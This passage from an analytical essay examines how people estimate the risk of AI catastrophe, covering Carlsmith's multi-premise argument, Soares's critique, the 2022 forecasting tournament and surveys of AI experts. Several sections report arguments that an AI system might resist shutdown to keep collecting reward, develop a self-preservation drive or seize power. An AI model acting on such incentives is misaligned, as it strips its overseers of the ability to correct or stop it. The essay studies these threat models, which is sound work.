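The critics accept the law but doubt the numbers that people put into it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the problem in *The multiple stage fallacy*, using an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, so his chance of the nomination should have been 25% by Silver's numbers, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

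Yudkowsky finds three common mistakes in forecasts like this:

- People do not change their minds enough when they imagine the early stages coming true.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

Failing to update enough as a candidate passes each stage can make a forecast much too low. Suppose a contest has six stages and two equally common kinds of candidate, strong ones who pass each stage 90% of the time and weak ones who pass 10% of the time. A candidate picked at random has a 50% chance of passing any particular stage, and multiplying six of these chances gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%, because half of the candidates are strong and 53% of those succeed. Anyone who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong and has an 81% chance of passing the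 other two.

Here the stages are correlated because a single hidden cause affects all of them. The multiplication rule still works, but only if the forecaster uses 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second and close to 90% for each stage after that. Few people would write down such high numbers in advance.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, grants that a low forecast like Silver's 2% might not have been a mistake in August 2015, since Trump surprised many people. It argues that Silver more likely erred by assuming that Trump, after winning the first four stages, would still have only even odds at each of the last two. It also notes that Silver's final stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

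Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016) replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had looked for other routes and found none worth including. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine that three surprising things have happened and then judge how likely a fourth is. But he thinks two examples of failure don't show that the method does more harm than good. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly.

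Kaufman's point is good, because neither side has scored the method on a large set of forecasts. His business example favours step-by-step estimates, but businesses have data on each step and can correct a number that turns out wrong. Carlsmith had no such data for disempowerment.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain usually give each step of an argument a probability near 50%, so the estimate from an argument with *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the number of steps largely determined it.

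Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version, which gave 65% for Timelines, 35% for Alignment difficulty and 20% for the rest. It also came to about 5%, but this is weak evidence in his favour because he had deliberately made the versions agree. In his replies to Soares, he argues that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in choosing steps that match the real causes, so that a hidden cause driving several steps becomes a step of its own.

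There is no single correct list of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same argument but separates out the claim that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. A forecaster who added that as a seventh premise at 70% would cut Carlsmith's 5.1% to 3.6%. That would be a mistake if the Timelines premise already covers the point, since the planning systems it describes could hardly understand the value of power over people without knowing something about their own situation.

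### When survival needs several things to go right

An argument can also list what must go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith wrote a positive version of his own argument, in which only one of the six premises has to be false for humanity to survive. This gives a 95% chance of survival. Soares objected that this only restates the original. He thinks the real test is to list the conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive and see whether they give a similar probability.

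He offered an example with numbers that he said were not his own. Suppose that to reach 2070 alive, humanity needs all of the following:

- at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
- a fairly easy technical problem (75%)
- researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it (60%)

Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, which implies a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. None of the three seems extreme, yet the resulting chance of catastrophe is about fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate.

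Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on the claim that humanity needs all three, and that this claim is far from certain. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance. His objection can be put into the calculation. Let *m* be the chance that humanity survives even though at least one of the three conditions fails. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.775 × (1 − *m*):

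| Chance of surviving without all three (*m*) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 93% | 5% |

Soares's list leads to Carlsmith's 5% if humanity is very good at recovering once things have started to go wrong, and to something near Soares's own 77% if it can't recover at all. Carlsmith and Soares are both estimating this ability to recover. The superforecasters and specialists disagreed about much the same thing when they gave 5% and 50% for Disempowerment.

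The forecaster Eli Lifland, one of the twelve reviewers, gave another reason to write survival as the conjunction. Lifland thinks the six premises lead people to ask whether one particular AI system would take over, when they should ask whether the world can reach a state in which no developer ever releases a system that does. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

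In this case, correlation lowers the risk instead of raising it. If all 20 developers rely on the same safety method, which either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the risk falls back to 5%. A forecaster who ignores correlation will underestimate AI risk in a chain of steps towards disaster and overestimate it in a chain of steps towards safety. Accounting for correlation in only one of the two chains will bias the forecast.

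Lifland put the risk from the six premises at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%. Lifland is a founder of Samotsvety, the generalist group that made the forecast on the risk of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine. A strong record on short-range questions therefore does not always go with a low estimate of AI risk.

Soares's estimates show how much confidence each step needs for the total to be high. For the three-step argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version he chose numbers quickly and got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that even he was underestimating the later steps. A sceptic could reply that Soares has not allowed for the ways his account might be wrong, since 95% leaves little room for error on a question nobody has tested.

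A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith first shared his work, made the opposite complaint. An estimate of 5% means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen, which the commenter called "an awful lot of confidence". But whether 95% is a lot depends on the event. Most people are more than 95% sure that an unusual thing they have just heard described won't happen, and they are usually right. The disagreement comes back to the starting point, which depends on whether an AI takeover is an unusual story or the ordinary result of building machines more capable than people.

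### How much weight to give the argument

All of this concerns the numbers inside the argument. A forecaster must also decide how far to trust the argument as a whole, and this formula combines it with a base rate:

p = w·a + (1 − w)·b

The final forecast *p* is a weighted average of *a*, the risk if the argument is sound, and *b*, the base rate. The weight on *a* is *w*, the probability that the argument is sound. Solving for the weight gives w = (p − b)/(a − b).

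Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of AI extinction is 25% if the argument for it is sound and 0.1% if it isn't. The superforecasters' XPT median of 0.38% then corresponds to about a 1% chance that the argument is sound, and the specialists' 3% to about a 12% chance. So the two groups could agree about the base rate and what the argument implies, and differ only in how likely they think the argument is to be sound.

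The weights depend heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured:

| Risk if the argument is sound (*a*) | Weight behind 0.38% | Weight behind 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 59% |
| 25% | 1% | 12% |
| 77% | 0.4% | 4% |

In every row the specialists' weight is about ten times the superforecasters', because both groups start from the same base rate, but the absolute weights differ widely between rows. Saying that superforecasters give the argument "1% credence" therefore assumes a value for *a*. The groups could also give the argument the same weight, 12%, and disagree about *a*. The superforecasters would then have to think the risk is only about 2.5% even if the argument is sound.

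Good Judgment's review suggests that at least part of the disagreement is about *a*. Even when the superforecasters had to assume that powerful, badly aligned AI systems existed and had already done a trillion dollars of damage, they gave only a 5% chance that humanity would lose power, so they were disputing a step in the argument. That 5% may also reflect some general distrust of long causal chains, which is common among generalists, and no one can fully separate that distrust from disagreement with the step by looking at the numbers.

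The formula also simplifies by treating *b* as the base rate. Strictly, *b* is the risk if the argument is unsound, and an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. If Carlsmith's premises are wrong in detail but AI could still destroy humanity by some other route, *b* is higher than a base rate calculated from past technologies.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

The formula comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which deals with very small probabilities. In its example, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance of error.

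Serious errors are fairly common in science. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They distinguish mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modelling mistake. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored reactions in one form of lithium. Fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

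Their main example resembles Carlsmith's problem because it involves a long chain of reasoning. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

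The argument relied partly on the Moon and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, without correcting for the survivorship problem that also affects base rates for extinction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

An even smaller number came up in the debate over the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, so it can only mean that the risk is negligible if the physics is right.

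Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises low estimates of AI risk and lowers high ones. Suppose a superforecaster reaches 0.38% by a careful argument that has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is. The combined forecast is 0.84%, more than double the original. Now suppose Soares's 77% also has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The combined forecast is about 69%, which is about 8 percentage points lower but only a tenth less than the original.

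Ord and colleagues say the effect is symmetrical, and that they look only at upward corrections because they chose to study arguments for very low risks. The paper therefore gives no direct support to specialists who think AI is very dangerous, whose own long arguments could also contain mistakes. It does count against anyone who trusts a tiny risk estimate because each step leading to it looked solid.

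A forecaster can guard against a flawed argument by finding several independent arguments for the same conclusion. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis used three, all of which would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be in doubt. Physics implies that small black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, so any dangerous ones produced by natural collisions would be noticeable. If that argument also failed, the survival of dense old stars would still show that black holes cannot swallow the Earth quickly.

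Neither group of AI forecasters is independent in this way. Carlsmith discussed the subject mostly with people who already worried about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. The superforecasters saw one another's reasoning on Good Judgment's platform before giving their final answers, and their median for Disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5% between September 2022 and May 2023. Good arguments and new people joining may each explain part of that change, but the final medians do not represent 21 separate judgments.

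## How far apart the groups were in the 2022 tournament, and why debate did not help

Good Judgment's superforecasters judged Carlsmith's argument mostly among themselves. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put superforecasters and specialists on the same teams and offered them money for persuading one another, but neither group changed its forecasts much.

### How the tournament worked

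The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results, done with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses these two numbers, but its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it counts. Besides the AI specialists, 15 specialists studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biology or climate.

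The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. The organisers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and specialists in teams with specialists from all the fields. The teams discussed the questions and members revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and the members argued and revised again.
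4. Each merged team read the forecasts and reasoning of the other teams, and members could revise one last time.

The tournament had 59 questions, many with several deadlines. Everyone had to forecast extinction and catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The Black Death might not qualify, because it killed people over several decades. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as the cost of training the largest AI model. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). They wrote more than five million words of explanation, and each team summarised its members' arguments in a "rationale".

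The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and bonuses for explanations that other people found persuasive. For questions about later dates they used reciprocal scoring, rewarding those who best predicted what the superforecasters and specialists would say. This gave everyone a reason to learn what the other side thought, but no direct reason to agree with it.

### The forecasts on AI

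The table gives the median forecasts for AI, with the specialists' figures coming from the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

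The specialists' median estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio shrinks because the superforecasters expected nearly all the risk to come after 2050. Going by the medians, they placed only about 8% of the century's extinction risk before 2050, compared with 37% for the specialists.

The groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how bad one would be. Dividing each group's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 by its probability of an AI catastrophe suggests that superforecasters thought about 18% of such catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, and specialists about 25%. That is a difference of a factor of 1.4. The groups' probabilities of a catastrophe differed by a factor of 5.6, and the two factors multiply to give the eightfold gap in their extinction forecasts.

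Outside AI, the two groups also disagreed about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but they gave nearly the same chance, about 0.004%, of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ezra Karger says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he had expected specialists might simply be more worried about everything. The natural-causes result counts against that, since specialists gave a tiny number where the geological record supports one. Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that both groups gave sensible and similar forecasts on questions with plenty of past data, as they did on global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

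After the tournament, superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded in 2022, even though they considered nuclear weapons the bigger danger. A person can therefore think the specialists' estimate is eight times too high and still agree with them about how to spend additional money.

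### What the two sides wrote

The team rationales sort arguments by whether they favour a low or a high forecast, without identifying which group made each one. But the superforecasters gave most of the low forecasts, so the sorting is a fair guide to each side's case.

People with low forecasts mainly argued that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people live in tribes without outside contact, which is twice the threshold for extinction. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to hunt down because they pose no threat to it. Others expected the great powers' armed forces to fight back, or governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous. One forecaster wrote that "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI."

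People with high forecasts started from an AI system's incentives. They argued that a system trained to collect a reward would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not collect the reward afterwards. It might also kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding. These forecasters expected people to give AI control of important systems because it would run them more efficiently, and armed forces to do so because it would make decisions faster. They thought a system that could improve itself might gain power too quickly for anyone to react. One team added that "all it takes is one careless actor".

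The argument from remote tribes is as mechanistic as the argument about switching AI off, so the groups did not simply divide into generalists who used base rates and specialists who reasoned about causes. Sceptics did use base rates, but mostly as evidence about forecasters. They recalled that enthusiasts had wrongly predicted human-level AI before, and that the internet had raised economic growth less than people had hoped. It is reasonable to judge forecasters by their failed predictions, but those failures are only a rough guide to what a technology will do.

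The argument from remote tribes also explains less of the gap than its popularity suggests. It applies to extinction but hardly at all to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, for which the groups' estimates already differed by a factor of 5.6. As a reader pointed out under Hadshar's post, it also has little bearing on the outcome Carlsmith had in mind, in which people survive but permanently lose control. The superforecasters might have thought that more likely than extinction.

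### Disagreement about when, and about what happens next

A low forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 could mean that a person thinks powerful AI will be harmless, or only that it will arrive late. Answers to the tournament's questions about timing suggest that late arrival was not the main source of disagreement. The median specialist expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060, both well before 2100. The gap was similar for when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers (2038 and 2050).

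The groups differed much more about what AI would do to the economy. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Growth that fast has never happened, so the base rate is close to zero. A specialist can reply that machines able to do most human work have never existed either. Superforecasters seem to have accepted that such machines would come, and then relied on past growth to predict their effects.

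After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arose by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. It also asked for the chance of extinction given 15% growth in a year. The table covers the 78 superforecasters and the 21 to 23 AI specialists who answered. The first row repeats their tournament forecasts, which differ slightly from the medians for all participants.

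| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if 15% growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if 15% growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 raised both groups' forecasts but left most of the gap in place. The gap grew in percentage points, from about 1.8 to 5. If the groups had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, their forecasts should have converged under this assumption.

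The rows for 2200 show that superforecasters thought the risk would triple between 2100 and 2200, while specialists thought it would barely rise. The superforecasters apparently expected AI to take much longer to become deadly after it arrives, so some of the disagreement is still about timing. The ninefold gap also shrank to threefold under the assumption of very fast growth, which superforecasters had called very unlikely. With only 23 specialists, a few changed answers could shift a median from 3% to 6%, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

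The answers are also hard to reconcile. If the median superforecaster thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070 and would then bring a 1% risk of extinction, the overall risk should be at least 0.5%, but the median estimate was 0.225%. The specialists' 6% risk given AGI likewise implies an overall risk of at least 3%, but they gave 2%. But the medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median overall risk, and the tournament's list of abilities was probably easier to meet than the survey's definition of AGI.

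The survey's wording may be another reason. As Hadshar quotes it, the question was about "human extinction" and did not specify that AI had to cause it. Tournament participants had separately forecast extinction by 2100 from any cause, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for specialists, the same figures people later gave when assuming AGI. Some survey answers may have been forecasts of extinction from any cause, in which case even the modest rise in the table overstates how much timing mattered.

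### Whether the two sides really argued

Karger and colleagues conclude in their 2025 journal article on the tournament that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. People who start from different odds and find an argument equally strong will still end up apart, so failing to converge is not irrational in itself. But the forecasts barely moved, even though both sides should shift when they hear something new and take some notice when informed people disagree with them.

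Several participants blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, would have preferred to spend the time on a few decisive questions, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers asked each person to cover at least 15 questions and encouraged more. Others, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describe slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous participants. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the discussion had lost momentum. Another complained about careless answers, including a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born.

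According to another commenter, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the specialists dropped out. Anyone who left before the mixed teams formed could not have been persuaded by the other side. If the medians include their forecasts, the two groups would look more stubborn than the people who stayed were.

The institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, so poor discussion can't be the whole explanation. McCluskey thought the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, which suggests that extra months in the same format would have achieved little.

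### Whether the sceptics had heard enough

Alexander thinks the arguments about AI were new to many participants, and that even a clever person could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. McCluskey's account partly supports this. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, they began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the person had other doubts that never came up.

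Lack of exposure may have contributed to the gap, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because forecasts changed little after more exposure. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, and GPT-4 the following March. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most kept their forecasts. The median among superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises rose only from 0.3% to 1%.

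McCluskey also complained that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the specialists he met, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of them. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and the institute says its specialists included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. Still, if others had the same experience, superforecasters had less reason to defer to the specialists on their teams.

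Before the tournament, Alexander put the chance of extinction caused by AI at about 33%. Both groups' estimates were far lower, and he could find no serious fault in how the institute had chosen or paid the participants, but he lowered his own only to between 20% and 25%. When he read the sceptics' arguments, he found them weak and became less willing to defer to the sceptics. Discussion may have had the same effect inside the tournament, since a bare number from a respected forecaster can be more persuasive than the reasons behind it.

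### Forecasting without a penalty for error

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. If they had spent months carefully weighing the other side's case, they should have had a better idea of what the other side believed.

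The asteroid question is a rough test of this idea. Nobody will get feedback on a forecast of natural extinction by 2100 either, yet the two groups gave nearly the same answer, so a lack of feedback cannot be enough to drive people apart. It probably matters most when there is also no past record to constrain forecasts. The evidence is also mainly about the worried side, although sceptics were just as safe from embarrassment and may have been just as selective.

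Short-range questions might have supplied the missing feedback, but the organisers had not found the right ones. Ezra Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found hardly any difference in their short-run forecasts. If both sides expect the same thing in 2030, events in 2030 cannot show which is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, by mid-2025, specialists and generalists had been about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

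### Who chose to take part

Clancy, an economist studying whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics, had to decide which group's forecasts to use. He gave the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right, partly because he suspects that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are unusually likely to become specialists in them. As evidence, he compares forecasts of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance, and the third least worried gave it 0.01%. Opinions about AI should have almost no bearing on the risk of natural catastrophes, so general pessimism may have influenced both forecasts.

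This seems at odds with the two groups' close agreement on natural extinction. Both results could hold if pessimism varies more between individuals than between professions. Another explanation is that some people write 0.1% when they mean "almost impossible" and others write 0.01%, a habit that would produce a correlation across every unlikely risk.

Short-range forecasting contests probably favour people who expect things to stay the same, which may be why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would enter and win them. Clancy sees no reason why they would, and argues in effect that contests correct general over-optimism by scoring it, while specialists may go through a career without anyone scoring their pessimism. Contests do correct over-optimism about elections and gold prices, but none has scored anyone on a technology that could end civilisation.

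The way the organisers recruited probably produced a more worried group of specialists. The spring 2022 call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and sent applicants to a form with questions about their views on existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the specialists had spent more than 200 hours working directly on such risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Spending that much time on the problem is a sign of expertise, but also of having already decided that it deserves a career.

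Many AI researchers outside effective altruism also worry about AI. In the AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers who publish at a leading machine-learning conference, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. "Catastrophic outcomes" is looser than the XPT's definitions, and researchers who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer such a survey. Even so, if the tournament had recruited fewer effective altruists, the specialists' median would probably have been lower but still above the superforecasters'.

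Ezra Karger points out that selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend dozens of hours forecasting. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the specialists were wrong and the questions would be no fun. If many others declined for the same reasons, the typical superforecaster is even less worried than the XPT's median suggests.

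All participants also saw the same list of earlier estimates of AI risk in their background material. A reader of Hadshar's post counted seven estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and suggested that the specialists had stayed close to those figures. A participant who put the chance of AI extinction at 22% suspected that people treated the highest estimates on the list, around 10%, as the most extreme view they could respectably hold. The list may therefore have raised some forecasts and kept others from going higher. It cannot explain the gap between the groups by itself, because the superforecasters saw the same estimates and their final forecasts were far lower.

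### What the best predictors of other people thought

The people who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks themselves, as these medians for 2100 show:

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-predicting fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Best-predicting fifth of AI specialists (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

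The same pattern appears for extinction from any cause. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' views put the risk at 0.4%, while the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among specialists, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a reason to trust low estimates, since the people who best knew what others believed presumably also best understood their arguments.

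A simpler possible explanation for the same result is that people assume others think roughly as they do. The two groups' medians for extinction from any cause were 1% and 6%, so someone who believes the risk is 2% would guess both fairly well, while someone who believes it is 30% would miss both badly, even if the true risk were 30%. This would also explain why worried people overestimated everyone else's worry.

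The superforecasters beat the specialists at reciprocal scoring overall, but only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. The two groups predicted the specialists' forecasts about equally well, although a general skill at reading other people's beliefs should have given the superforecasters an advantage there too. Hadshar therefore suggests that their advantage may come from belonging to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together. The superforecasters also had their own forum, where the organisers recruited some of them.

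The tie also shows that the superforecasters knew roughly how worried the specialists were. They had not found the specialists' reasons good enough. Some evidence suggests that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody can yet check whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

### Specialists who disagree with one another

Estimates among the XPT's specialists ranged from 1.1% to 32%, a spread that a single median does not show. The AI specialists who predicted best gave a lower extinction risk than the typical superforecaster. Opinions among well-known AI researchers range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of catastrophe to Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

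*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the reasons for such differences. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of those who replied were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. The few AI safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

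The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to agree that AI systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The average answers differed most between safety researchers and everyone else:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
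|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups agreed with the last statement on average, so the academics and engineers were not dismissing the subject. But a panel of mostly safety researchers would give very different answers from a panel of mostly engineers, although both could fairly call themselves AI specialists. The XPT's 32 AI specialists presumably included both kinds, and their median depends on the mix.

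Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas. The best-known safety idea on the list was the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but a third of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the technical name for Carlsmith's starting idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The people least familiar with the safety ideas were also the least worried, so many of the specialists who dismiss the danger may never have seen the full argument for it.

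The survey cannot show that learning the argument makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the first few pages silly will stop. The sample was also small. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people. Engineers who doubt the danger may never have studied the theory of how AI systems could seek power, but the most worried experts knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning.

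## What each side accepts as evidence

Some readers of the XPT thought its two groups failed to agree because they argued too little, or because the participating specialists made a poor case for worrying. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a much smaller study. It paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to argue for eight weeks and work together to find questions whose answers would change their minds, a format called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025, which Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

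The organisers chose both groups for their opinions. The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain specialists. The organisers expected the 11 people in the concerned group to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first of them, and the organisers then looked for other AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew AI well. Several people in the concerned group had strong public forecasting records. The medians therefore reflect the views of people chosen for being sceptical or concerned, and are a poor guide to what superforecasters or AI specialists in general think.

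Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a future in which billions of people survive under the permanent control of AI, which Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise shared the concerned group's probabilities, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

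| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that governments and the public had responded to AI more seriously than they expected in the months after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Because a forecast should already reflect the changes a person expects to make to it, this sceptic multiplied theirs by ten.

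Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Understanding the other side was not enough

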